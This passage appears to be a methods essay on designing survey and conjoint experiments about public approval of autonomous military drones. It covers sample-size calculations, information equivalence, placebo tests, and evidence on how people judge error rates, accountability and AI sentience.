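The simplest experiment uses a fixed text. Half the sample reads the vignette above, and the other half reads the same text with level 4 in place of level 3. This design needs few respondents and gives a clear answer about one case. But it can't show whether people would react the same way if the drone were filming soldiers or had a 70% chance of success.

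Researchers can answer those questions with a factorial vignette, which varies all six attributes. But the order of the information is hard to change, because sentences that refer to earlier ones stop making sense when they are moved. If civilian deaths always come last, part of their apparent effect may be due to their position.

The researcher can shuffle the rows of a conjoint table. Bansak and colleagues recommend randomizing the order for each respondent and keeping it the same across that person's rounds, since a new order every time would be tiring. A table is also quick to read, so respondents can judge many profiles.

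There is some evidence that tables work better than vignettes. Bansak and colleagues describe a validation study that compared survey answers with the results of real Swiss votes on citizenship applications. The vignettes gave effects in the same direction as an otherwise identical conjoint table, but consistently closer to zero, apparently because respondents were less engaged. Tables with two profiles also tended to do better than tables with one. This was a single study about judging people, so the results may not carry over to weapons. Bansak and colleagues also warn that a table may lead people to consider each attribute separately rather than the scenario as a whole. That would be a drawback here, because people who do this may not notice that autonomy seems worse in an attack than in surveillance.

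A table with two drones looks like the best choice for this design, mainly because estimating the interaction between autonomy and mission takes so many answers. A researcher could give each person in a separate part of the sample a single vignette and check whether the main results agree.

### Ratings and choices

A forced choice between two drones can't show whether people accept either one, so the main question should have respondents rate each drone: "How strongly do you approve or disapprove of the army using this drone?" With four answers from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve", the researcher can report the share who approve and identify people who reject every drone they see.

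People who would reject both options can be common. Bansak and colleagues mention an immigration study in which sizable fractions of Americans rejected both of the immigrants they were shown when allowed to.

A respondent can give every drone the same middling rating without thinking about trade-offs. A forced choice may make people think harder and adds only a few seconds per round, so it is worth including one after the ratings. When Bansak and colleagues asked 503 people to rate possible Democratic presidential candidates and choose between them, the two sets of AMCEs were similar. They say this happens often but not always.

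The wording of the rating question also matters. Lushenko asked officers how much they trusted the AI, and defined trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected. That suits a study of whether officers will work with AI, but it could miss objections to autonomy, because a person can trust a drone to hit its target and still think that the army shouldn't use it.

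### Profiles that make no sense

If the computer draws every attribute independently, one profile in six will describe an unarmed surveillance drone that is likely to kill five civilians. Lushenko's design had the same problem, since it could produce an AI used as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties. Lushenko acknowledged this but argued that such combinations resemble the uncertainty and lack of information in military planning. This is only partly convincing, because uncertainty explains why an officer can't predict the deaths, but respondents are told about the deaths and have to imagine how a relay could cause them.

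One option is to keep these profiles, which leaves every attribute independent of the others and makes the analysis simple. Odd profiles don't seem to make respondents much less attentive, so the main concern is that they can distort the estimates. Suppose full autonomy, compared with human approval, lowers support for surveillance by 4 points when nobody dies. When the profile mentions five deaths, respondents imagine that the drone is armed after all, and support falls by 16 points. Half of the surveillance profiles mention deaths, so the estimated effect for surveillance is −10. If the effect for attacks is −20 with or without deaths, the interaction appears to be 10 points, but it is 16 for surveillance that could happen.

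A second option is to exclude the 48 impossible profiles and keep the other 240. The missing combinations would distort a simple comparison of averages, as in the missile-defense example, so the researcher should compare surveillance only with attacks that kill no civilians.

How the computer excludes impossible profiles also affects the AMCE of autonomy, which depends on the mix of missions. If it redraws the whole profile whenever it gets an impossible one, surveillance falls from a third of the profiles to a fifth, because only one of the five remaining combinations of mission and deaths involves surveillance. Drawing the mission first and then the deaths keeps the missions equally common. Researchers also have to specify the exclusion in the analysis software. One conjoint package for R, listed on R-universe, by default treats all levels as equally likely and no combination as missing.

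Researchers shouldn't exclude a profile just because it is rare. Bansak and colleagues point out that unusual profiles make it possible to separate attributes that normally go together. They give the example of Barack Obama, whose background would have seemed unlikely for the next US president in 2006. Attacks on people by drones that nobody can stop may be rare, but the study couldn't answer its main question without scenarios that describe them.

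The third option is to draw each profile as often as it occurs in reality. De la Cuesta and colleagues propose drawing each attribute separately when researchers know only how common each level is, but this still produces impossible profiles. If 60% of uses were surveillance and 10% killed civilians, separate draws would make 6% of the profiles surveillance flights that kill civilians. A researcher who knows how often each type of mission kills civilians can avoid this by drawing mission and deaths jointly and the other attributes separately.

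Realistic frequencies make the average more relevant, but they leave few observations of rare uses. If 90% of the profiles were surveillance and 10% were attacks, a study would need 2.8 times as many answers to estimate the interaction as precisely as with an even split. For the drone study, where the frequencies are mostly unknown, it seems best to exclude the 48 impossible profiles, draw the three missions equally often and report the effect of autonomy for each.

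### How many answers the study needs

Start with a simplified study that has two levels of autonomy (human approval and full autonomy) and two missions (attack and surveillance), all equally common. Each person rates one profile, and about half of the people approve. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level. The number of answers needed at each level of autonomy is

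> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the people say yes, and it counts twice because the researcher compares two averages. For an effect of 10 points, d is 0.10 and n is 392, so the study needs 784 answers in total.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages, one for each combination of autonomy and mission. The number of answers needed for each combination is

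> m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / d²

An interaction of 10 points requires 784 answers in each of the four combinations, or 3,136 in total. That is four times as many as for the main effect, because each average uses a quarter of the sample instead of half, and the errors of four averages add up instead of the errors of two.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which widens the gap in required sample size. If autonomy lowers approval by 12.5 points for attacks and 7.5 for surveillance, the average effect is 10 points and the interaction is 5. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so the interaction now needs 12,544 answers, 16 times as many as the main effect. If autonomy matters only for attacks, the interaction is twice the average effect, and both need the same sample size.

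The full design needs more answers because it has more levels:

| Quantity to detect, 10 points each | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Main effect, two levels of autonomy | 784 |
| Interaction, two levels of autonomy and two missions | 3,136 |
| Main effect between two of the four levels of autonomy | 1,568 |
| Interaction, four levels of autonomy and three missions | 9,408 |
| The same, comparing surveillance only with attacks that kill no civilians | 14,112 |

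In the last two rows, the researcher still compares two levels of autonomy and two missions, but many answers concern other levels and don't help with that comparison. In the final row, excluding impossible profiles also removes half of the attacks from the comparison with surveillance.

If each respondent rates ten drones in five pairs, 14,112 answers would require about 1,400 people, who would complete about 7,000 choice tasks in total. That is within the usual range for conjoint studies. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* cites a literature review in which the middle half of studies had between 3,000 and 11,000 choice tasks across all respondents.

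But the effect may be smaller than 10 points. According to *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, the median AMCE in 15 highly cited forced-choice experiments was 5 points. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about 56,000 answers in the full design. A researcher who expects effects that small should reduce the design to two levels of autonomy and two missions, or not try to estimate the interaction.

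A study that is too small can miss real effects and give misleading estimates of others. Only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance in a small sample, so the significant ones tend to be exaggerated, and some have the wrong sign. Simulations in *Subjects, Trials, and Levels* (Stefanelli and Lukac, 2020) showed that these errors were especially pronounced for significant effects below 3 points when a study had fewer than 3,000 tasks or an attribute had more than 15 levels. In *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments*, Schuessler and Freitag (2020) provide formulas for forced choices and also caution against small samples, particularly for interactions.

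### Several answers from one person

The calculation above treats ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people. That goes against the usual advice to cluster standard errors by respondent, but Schuessler and Freitag argue that clustering is unnecessary and doesn't affect power.

For ratings, it depends on how much people differ in their reaction to autonomy. Someone who approves of nearly everything doesn't cause much trouble, because the computer draws a new level of autonomy for each profile and this person's high ratings go to all levels alike. But if autonomy decides everything for some people and nothing for others, ten answers from one person mostly repeat the same information. With two equally common levels of autonomy and about 50% approval, the number of answers needed for the main effect grows by a factor of

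> 1 + (k − 1) × v

where k is the number of ratings per person and v is the variance, across people, of autonomy's effect. Suppose a tenth of people approve of every human-controlled use and no autonomous one, while the rest don't care about autonomy. The average effect is −10 points and v is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With ten ratings each, the factor is 1.81, and the simplified study needs about 1,420 ratings instead of 784.

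Clustering increases the sample needed for the interaction by less, because each person sees only a few of the relevant profiles. If a tenth of people object to autonomy only in attacks, clustering adds about 5% to the sample, bringing the full study to nearly 1,500 people. People probably differ a lot in how they feel about autonomous weapons, so clustering is safer.

### Stopping rules and multiple tests

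Checking the results of an online survey every day as answers arrive, and stopping when they become significant, increases the risk of a false positive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* simulated repeated checking for an attribute that had no effect, testing after the first 100 respondents and again after every ten more. By 2,500 respondents, about 35% of the simulated studies had found a "significant" effect at some point, instead of the intended 5%.

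The paper's method replaces ordinary confidence intervals with wider ones that remain valid however often the researcher checks the data. In simulations with typical effects and sample sizes, studies often had at least an even chance of stopping early, and the average reduction in sample size frequently exceeded 25% of the planned sample. The researcher can also decide to stop once an interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero. That rule suits the interaction between autonomy and mission, because a precise estimate near zero would be an important result. Before looking at any data, the researcher has to fix a setting that determines the sample size at which the method is most precise.

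Testing many effects also produces false positives. Comparing each level with a baseline gives ten AMCEs in the drone design, and autonomy alone has 21 interactions with the other attributes. If none of the 21 were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, but applying it to the ten AMCEs would raise the required sample by about 70%.

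Choosing one or two main tests in advance keeps the required sample smaller. For this study, they could be the average effect of full autonomy compared with human approval, and the difference in that effect between attacks and surveillance. Splitting the 5% significance level between the two tests increases the required sample by about a fifth, from roughly 1,500 people to 1,800. The researcher can still report all other results as exploratory.

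Readers can trust this choice only if the researcher made it before seeing the results, which is why Bansak and colleagues consider preregistration especially valuable for conjoint experiments. The preregistered plan should name the main tests and specify the sample size or stopping rule. It should also cover decisions that could change the results without readers noticing, such as whether "somewhat approve" counts as approval, which profiles the computer excludes and how much weight each mission gets.

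Researchers who can't predict which interactions matter can instead use the single test in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022), which checks whether an attribute makes any difference. The test redraws the attribute many times using the study's randomization rules, then checks whether a machine-learning model finds a stronger pattern in the real data than in the redrawn versions. It can detect that autonomy matters even if the AMCE is zero because autonomy raises approval of some uses and lowers approval of others. But the test doesn't identify which uses are responsible.

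### Using generative AI

Language models can now write the scenarios. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) introduced GenerativeConjoint, a free platform that turns each profile into a short text or an image. The researcher writes general instructions, the platform adds the profile's levels, and a model produces the scenario. In a demonstration, 55 people in the UK made 440 choices between pictures of care robots that differed in style, size, location and way of moving. Producing that many pictures by hand would have been slow and expensive. The demonstration showed that the software works but didn't compare the AI-made scenarios with ordinary tables.

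The main risk for a study of autonomy is that the language model adds details that aren't in the profile. Asked to describe a drone that nobody can stop, it might write that the drone "hunts" its target, or mention smoke and screaming. Everyone who gets that profile reads the same text, so a larger sample doesn't fix the problem. Brauner suggests generating several versions of each profile and assigning them at random. The platform has no automatic check that a text matches its profile, so the researcher has to read every version. It saves the instructions and the output, which other researchers need to check the wording.

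GenerativeConjoint allows up to six attributes with four levels each, which is just enough for the drone design. But it supports only forced choices, and it selects profiles for statistical efficiency instead of drawing them at random for each respondent. Simple software can assemble all 240 vignettes from 16 fixed phrases, with the same wording for a given level every time, so this study doesn't need a language model to write them.

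The platform can also suggest attributes. Brauner recommends this only for brainstorming and teaching, because a model may leave out an important attribute or combine two that the researcher needs to keep apart.

AI can also simulate the respondents. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* gave five models the demographic details of people in six published conjoint studies and had the models answer the same questions. The models usually got the direction of an effect right. But their estimates were often off by more than 5 points, which is as large as a typical AMCE, and were less reliable for subgroups. Switching models often changed the results by more than sampling error would. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the published results may have been in the tested models' training data, which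 would have made the task easier than predicting a new study.

Simulated respondents are useful for a trial run, which can reveal confusing profiles or errors in the analysis code, but they are a poor basis for choosing the sample size. If the simulation gives an effect of 10 points and the true effect is 5, the researcher will recruit only a quarter of the people the study needs.

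## Checking what respondents infer from autonomy

Every scenario leaves out details, and respondents fill them in. The drone vignette gives the chance of picking the wrong target and the likely number of civilian deaths, but not which country owns the drone, how carefully its army fights or whether anyone would face trial over a mistake. If people picture a more careless army when they read that nobody can stop the drone, the estimated effect of autonomy includes their dislike of careless armies. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample prevents this.

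### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe this problem formally. Applied to the drone, their account has four parts:

- Z, the text that the researcher varies (0 if an operator must approve the attack, 1 if nobody can stop it);
- D, the belief that the researcher wants the text to change (whether a human controls the attack);
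- B, the respondent's background beliefs, such as how careful the army is;
- Y, the respondent's answer.

Information equivalence is the condition that each respondent would have the same background beliefs whichever text they read:

> B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent

Only beliefs that could affect the answer matter, so it does no harm if people imagine a gray drone in one version and a green one in the other.

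In the earlier strike example, 60% approve with a human in control and 40% without. Suppose that neither text mentions deaths, and that each death people expect lowers approval by 4 points. If they expect one death with an operator and four without, the three extra deaths account for 12 of the 20 points, and everything else about autonomy accounts for 8. If people instead assume that an autonomous drone keeps soldiers safer, the estimate will understate their objection to autonomy.

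Dafoe and colleagues compare the text to an instrumental variable, a tool for studying a cause that researchers can't randomize directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether exercise lowers blood pressure and gives out gym vouchers by lottery. Comparing winners with losers isolates the effect of exercise only if the voucher affects blood pressure through exercise alone. If the gym also has a salad bar, the comparison mixes the effects of exercise and diet. In a survey, the text corresponds to the voucher, and the belief about who controls the drone corresponds to exercise.

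The comparison needs four assumptions. The researcher must assign the text at random, and one person's text must not affect another person's answer. The text must move some people's beliefs in the intended direction and nobody's in the opposite direction. Finally, it must affect the answer only through the intended belief. Statisticians call this last assumption the exclusion restriction, and random assignment does not guarantee it.

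If all four hold, researchers can estimate the effect of the belief on the people whose minds the text changed:

> effect of the belief = effect of the text on the answer / effect of the text on the belief

If a text lowers approval by 10 points but convinces only half of its readers that no human is in control, the belief lowers approval by 20 points among that half. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015) found such incomplete persuasion in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, an earlier version of the paper, when they measured how respondents interpreted the words "a democracy" in a scenario about a country building nuclear weapons. On a scale from −10 to 10, the words raised the country's perceived level of democracy by about 5.5 points, while a literal reading implied 8 to 11. Respondents apparently doubted that a full democracy would behave so aggressively. Some may likewise doubt that an army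 would launch a weapon it can't call back, so it helps to ask them who they think controls the drone.

Information equivalence usually fails because respondents reason sensibly. Suppose a respondent imagines 100 drone missions. An operator approves each attack in 80 of them, and nobody can intervene in the other 20. The respondent believes careless armies are responsible for 8 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. This person should think there is a 10% chance that the army is careless after reading that an operator approves each attack, and a 50% chance after reading that nobody can intervene. Dafoe and colleagues call this the "realistic Bayesian" model, in which people know roughly which features go together in the world and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Under this model, a background belief stays the same only if people think it is unrelated to autonomy. People who rely on stereotypes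 or half-remembered films would also draw inferences, though different ones.

Dafoe and colleagues found that only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

### Testing three remedies

A placebo test checks for an effect that should be zero. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023) document political scientists' increasing use of these tests in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*. In a survey experiment, the researcher asks about a background feature that the randomized attribute couldn't have changed, and compares the answers of people who read different versions of the scenario. A difference means that respondents inferred the feature from the attribute.

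In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues tried this with 3,080 Americans, extending an experiment on the "democratic peace", the observation that democracies rarely fight each other. Respondents read about a country that would soon have a nuclear bomb. The researchers randomly described it as a democracy or not and asked whether the United States should attack it. They also asked ten placebo questions about such things as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. These questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't treat the answers as consequences of democracy.

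There were three versions of the scenario:

| Version | What the researchers added | Inferences from "democracy" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | Detectable on all ten questions |
| Added details | Alliance and trade with the US, military strength | Smaller on these and related questions, still large on region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
| Embedded natural experiment | A chance event that decided whether the country was a democracy | Much smaller on most questions |

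An embedded natural experiment is a story in which something close to chance determines the attribute. In this case, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the military seized power, while in the other the president survived and so did democracy. Whether the shot kills the president reveals little about a country's wealth or religion, so a reader has no reason to infer them from the outcome. The natural experiment limited such inferences better than adding details to the scenario did, even for the features those details specified. In the 2015 version of the paper, however, Dafoe and colleagues still found detectable differences in what respondents inferred about region, religion and race.

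The researchers also told some respondents that the situation was general and not about any specific country in the news. This made little difference to what people inferred, so asking respondents to think about drones "in the abstract" is unlikely to help much.

In all three versions, people were less willing to attack a democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the natural experiment. A failed placebo test is therefore a reason to doubt an estimate but doesn't prove it wrong. The size of any error depends on how strongly the inferred features affect the answer.

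Adding details to a scenario can also strengthen unwanted inferences. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if researchers set the democratic-peace scenario in the Middle East, respondents would infer even more about religion from the word "democracy" than they would for the world as a whole. Similarly, specifying that the drone strike takes place in a crowded city might strengthen the inference that only a careless army would leave out the operator.

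### What people assume about errors

The most relevant background belief about autonomous weapons is probably that they make more mistakes. To study this belief, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans in June 2022 about a UN-backed operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village, using either a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot "decides which target to hit", or an autonomous drone, whose computer program decides. Everyone compared the same two drones, but the researchers varied what they told people about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and in one condition they also mentioned accountability.

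| Condition | Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None given | 16 of 216 (7%) |
| Equal risk | Same for both drones | 28 of 202 (14%) |
| Equal risk and responsibility | Same for both, with officers accountable | 31 of 189 (16%) |
| Unequal risk | Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 117 of 188 (62%) |
| Highly unequal risk | Much lower for the autonomous drone | 137 of 204 (67%) |

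The article reports most of these results as odds ratios, and the counts above were calculated from those ratios and the size of each group. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't, so in the control group they were 16/200, or 0.08. The odds ratio between equal risk and control was 2.01, so the odds under equal risk were 0.16 and the share who chose the autonomous drone was 0.16/1.16, or 14%. The odds ratio between a modest advantage and equal risk was 10.24, which raises the share to 62%, about four and a half times as large, even though the odds are about ten times as large.

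A large advantage added only 5 points more than a modest one (odds ratio 1.24), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With a margin of error of about 9 points, the true difference could be zero or more than 10. The step from 7% to 14% was significant in the main analysis (p = 0.034), but not when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population or excluded people who couldn't recall the stated risk.

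To find out what people assume when nobody tells them the risk, the researchers gave the control scenario to another 300 Americans. On average, these respondents put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. A question that gives no error rates therefore compares a drone that people think of as less accurate with one they think of as more accurate. Peace Research Center Prague has since found that people respond similarly to risk information in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

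The forced choice may explain why removing an assumed 18-point disadvantage changed so few choices while a modest advantage changed so many. Respondents could first answer "neither", but then had to pick a drone. Someone with even a slight preference for a human pilot would pick the remote-controlled drone if the risks were equal, but only people with a stronger preference would still pick it if the autonomous drone were safer. The jump to 62% suggests that many who wanted a pilot didn't want one enough to accept a higher risk to civilians, but it doesn't mean that 62% approved of the autonomous drone.

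Stating the error rates may also have drawn attention to risk. In the survey of 300, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone rose by 3.6% for each percentage point by which people's guesses favored it. At that rate, multiplying the odds by ten would take an advantage of about 66 points, yet a stated advantage that the researchers call modest did so. Guesses are imprecise, which makes their effect look smaller than it is. But a respondent who reads two error rates just before choosing between two drones may also conclude that the question is about error rates.

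### Accountability and dignity

In the responsibility condition, respondents read that military officers had a duty to minimize the risk and would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This barely changed the result, with 16% choosing the autonomous drone, compared with 14% of those who read only that the risks were equal. The researchers repeated the comparison in a survey of 1,037 people and again found no significant effect.

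That doesn't show that people are indifferent to accountability. In the larger survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. The text about accountable officers was meant to change these beliefs but had no significant effect on them, so the experiment couldn't test how people would respond if they thought someone would be held accountable for the deaths.

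Other evidence in *Algorithmic Aversion?* does suggest that most people aren't thinking about accountability. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned it when explaining their choice. In the larger survey, people who saw a gap in accountability were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone.

To study dignity, the researchers instead questioned 836 of the same people again a month after the main experiment and scored their concern for human dignity on three items. People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this relationship disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample, and it was not significant among those who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. Some correlation was almost inevitable because one item was agreement that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is close to asking about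 autonomous weapons again.

Few people seem to think in terms of dignity themselves. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between deaths by the two drones, although 41% considered killing by a computer program less ethical. Nobody used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice in the main experiment. Some wrote that a human should do any killing, or that computers have no compassion. These could be categorical objections, which need a different kind of test.

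### Stating a fact or leaving it out

To estimate how much of the objection to autonomy comes from expecting more civilian deaths, a researcher can ask respondents how many deaths they expect and test whether the answers predict approval. The result is only a correlation, because the researcher has randomized autonomy but not the expectation. Someone who distrusts technology, for example, may both expect more deaths and dislike the drone for other reasons.

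Dafoe and colleagues point to an alternative from the political scientists Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, which is to randomize the information instead. Half of the respondents read a scenario that doesn't mention deaths, and the other half read one that gives the same number whoever controls the drone. In both halves, the researcher randomly varies autonomy. Here are some invented approval rates:

| | Deaths not mentioned | Five deaths in either case |
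|---|---|---|
| Operator approves | 60% | 50% |
| Nobody can stop the drone | 40% | 38% |
| Effect of autonomy | −20 | −12 |

The −12 is the "controlled direct effect", meaning the effect of autonomy with expected deaths fixed at five. The difference between the two effects is the "eliminated effect":

> eliminated effect = −20 − (−12) = −8 points

The 8-point reduction may occur because people expect autonomous drones to kill more civilians, but it could also occur without that inference. Suppose everyone expects ten deaths when the scenario doesn't give a number, whoever controls the drone, and the effect of autonomy is 20 points when people expect ten deaths and 12 when they expect five. Telling them to expect five then reduces the effect by 8 points, even though nobody inferred anything from autonomy. The eliminated effect combines inferences from autonomy with interactions between autonomy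 and expected deaths, and this design can't separate the two.

The method also assumes that a stated fact affects people only by changing what they believe. Someone who reads "five deaths" must react as they would have if they had guessed five. That would be false if the number made deaths seem more important, as the error rates may have done in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. The fact also mustn't push beliefs the wrong way, for example by making people who read a low number expect more deaths. If people only partly believe the number, the eliminated effect will usually be too small. A researcher who finds no difference should therefore check that the number changed expectations before ruling out deaths as an explanation.

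Holding a belief fixed can even make an effect larger. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen repeated the democratic-peace experiment with 1,247 Americans and told half of them that the country wanted nuclear weapons for a regional conflict. Calling the country a democracy had more than twice as large an effect on these respondents as on the others. One explanation they suggest is that the others had pictured a country like North Korea that threatened the United States directly, so its political system might have mattered less.

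The control and equal-risk groups in the Boko Haram experiment allow a rough version of this comparison. The remote-controlled drone led by 85 points when respondents had no information about risk and by 72 points when the risks were equal. The eliminated effect is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 12. Fear of errors could explain more than 13 of the 85 points, because the forced choice hides how much people's preferences weakened. Stating the risk also probably made respondents expect fewer mistakes from both drones, in addition to closing the gap between them. The researchers chose conservative risk figures, guided partly by data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian, and these figures are probably well below the 37% and 55% that people guessed.

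A better study would use ratings, but it would need a large sample. It would take 4,900 people, each rating one drone, to detect the 8 points in the invented example, by the earlier formula for interactions.

### Which beliefs to hold fixed

Researchers shouldn't always hold a belief fixed. Suppose a government plans to remove the operators from its drones and wants to know how the public will react. If removing them would cause more mistakes, or make people expect more, the public's reaction to those mistakes is part of the answer. But the government's army won't become more careless in other respects just because some people associate autonomy with careless armies. For this purpose, researchers should hold the army fixed and let expectations about mistakes vary.

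A researcher who wants to know whether people object to autonomy itself should hold accuracy and effectiveness constant. Accuracy is easy to hold constant because one can imagine the same error rate with or without an operator. The researcher can state that rate and ask respondents whether they believed it, and should do the same for effectiveness. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, people were more likely to choose the autonomous drone if they thought it would be better at achieving its mission, and the equal-risk text didn't address effectiveness.

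Accountability is harder because the word can refer to at least two things, whether anyone will face punishment and whether a person decided to kill this particular target. A scenario can keep punishment the same with or without an operator by specifying that the commander who launches the drone will stand trial for any unlawful deaths. But if the drone chose its target after launch, nobody made the decision that an operator would have made by approving the attack, and no wording can change that without changing the autonomy too. Respondents who object because nobody made that decision are objecting to autonomy itself, even if they call it a problem of accountability.

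Respondents may assign responsibility differently even when the outcome is the same. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) describes a University of Essex study, led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry, in which people blamed robots more for civilian deaths when the robots were described as more advanced, even though the incidents were identical. A researcher could include who would face punishment as a separate attribute, with levels such as "the commander" and "nobody". If respondents believe what they read, the remaining effect of autonomy would then include their reaction to the lack of a human decision, but not to the lack of punishment.

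Race raises a similar difficulty. Dafoe and colleagues replicated an experiment in which welfare applicants had names such as Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of each applicant's work reduced other inferences, but respondents still inferred that one applicant had grown up poorer than the other. Dafoe and colleagues found it hard to imagine a story in which chance assigns a person's race but leaves the rest of their background unchanged. Autonomy is easier to vary on its own, since an army can switch the same drone between control modes.

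### Whether autonomy suggests a mind

Respondents may also infer that an AI described as autonomous has feelings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In their first experiment, 254 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on and once decided to read about wind instead of doing math. In the other version, Corion couldn't do such things. Neither version stated whether Corion could feel anything.

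People rated Corion's sentience, its capacity to sense and feel, about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale in the autonomous version, a very large effect of 1.3 standard deviations. They also rated its mental capacities higher overall, on questions about both thinking and feeling.

In two later experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, the researchers also told respondents whether Corion was sentient. Autonomy still raised perceived sentience, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Telling respondents directly therefore seems to prevent most of the inference from autonomy to sentience, although this compares separate experiments with different participants.

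It isn't clear which way such an inference would bias a study of weapons. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across several studies that people dislike machines making moral decisions, including military ones, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. If so, a text that makes a drone seem more like a thinking being could reduce opposition and so hide some of the objection to autonomy. But this explanation relies on a mediation analysis, which has the same weakness as the correlation between expected deaths and approval unless the researchers also randomized perceptions of mind.

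Sentience could also make an AI more frightening, though the evidence is mixed. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing Corion as sentient made AI in general seem more harmful in one experiment, but not in the two that also specified how autonomous Corion was. Describing Corion as autonomous made AI in general seem slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, even when respondents knew whether Corion was sentient, so the fear of autonomy in these experiments doesn't seem to depend on imagining that the AI has feelings.

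Respondents would probably make fewer such inferences about a drone than about Corion. Corion chose its own goals, had colleagues and took the blame for a mistake at work, whereas an autonomous drone only picks targets for a mission someone else has set. It still makes sense to avoid phrases such as "the drone decides" or "the drone wants", and to ask a few respondents in a pilot whether they think the drone can feel anything.

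### A lottery for who controls the drone

A researcher can apply the idea of an embedded natural experiment to autonomy by describing an army that assigns the control mode by chance:

> An army is testing two ways of controlling the same model of drone. Before each mission, a computer picks one method at random, with a 50% chance of each, and nobody can change the result. Today's mission is to attack a group of insurgents. In earlier missions of this kind, the drones picked the wrong target 1% of the time with either method.

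Half the respondents then read that the computer picked the method in which "the drone picks a target but goes ahead only if an operator approves". The other half read that it picked the one in which "the drone picks a target and goes ahead without approval, and nobody can stop it after launch".

In the earlier example, careless armies carried out 18 of the 100 missions. If a lottery assigns the control mode, learning the result shouldn't change a respondent's estimate that the army has an 18% chance of being careless. But the lottery doesn't change what respondents think autonomy causes. They may still expect more mistakes without an operator, so the scenario also gives an error rate. A full version would also give the chance of success and the likely civilian deaths.

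Stating the 50% chance matters too. Dafoe and colleagues helped with an experiment on whether subsidized childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion. Respondents read that their employer gave out childcare places by lottery and that they had won or lost. The lottery reduced the difference between the employers that winners and losers pictured, but didn't eliminate it. The researchers suspected that a difference remained because the scenario didn't give the odds, so winners could assume that the firm offered many places, and losers that it offered only a few for publicity.

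The reason for the lottery also needs care. A shortage of operators would believably explain why some drones have none, but it would make autonomy look second-best. A lost radio connection would be worse, since respondents might react to the equipment failure.

After rating the drone, respondents would answer placebo questions such as:

- Before this test began, how careful was the army to avoid killing civilians?
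- Is the mission in a town or in open country?
- Does the army belong to a democracy?

The 2015 version of Dafoe and colleagues' paper recommends placebo questions that are both valid and powerful. A valid question is about something the attribute can't have changed, and a powerful one is about something people are likely to infer and that would affect their answer. The question about the army's earlier conduct should meet both criteria. "How many civilians will this attack kill?" would be powerful but not valid as a placebo, because removing the operator could change the number. It is still worth asking to check whether people believed the stated performance. These questions should come after the rating, so that they don't suggest inferences that could affect it.

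If 1,500 people each read one version, a placebo question has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. If the test detects no difference, the researcher should report the largest difference consistent with the data.

The best check would be to give another random part of the sample the same scenario without the lottery. If those respondents think the army is more careless when nobody can stop the drone, and respondents who read about the lottery don't, the lottery has prevented that inference. If autonomy also lowers approval less when the scenario includes the lottery, assumptions about the army may explain part of the original effect.

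Some people will be appalled that an army leaves such a decision to a lottery and will disapprove of both versions, leaving less room for autonomy to lower approval further. The estimate also applies only to an army willing to run such a test. Dafoe and colleagues point out that ordinary scenarios have a similar but less visible limit. Their respondents thought that the country building a nuclear bomb was much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe, whichever version they read.

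## Limiting errors in how people answer

A respondent can picture the drone the researcher had in mind and still give a misleading answer. People get bored, click the wrong button, hide embarrassing opinions, or say they would do things they never do. Some of these errors shrink the estimated effect of autonomy, while others can raise or lower it.

### Fatigue, shortcuts and order

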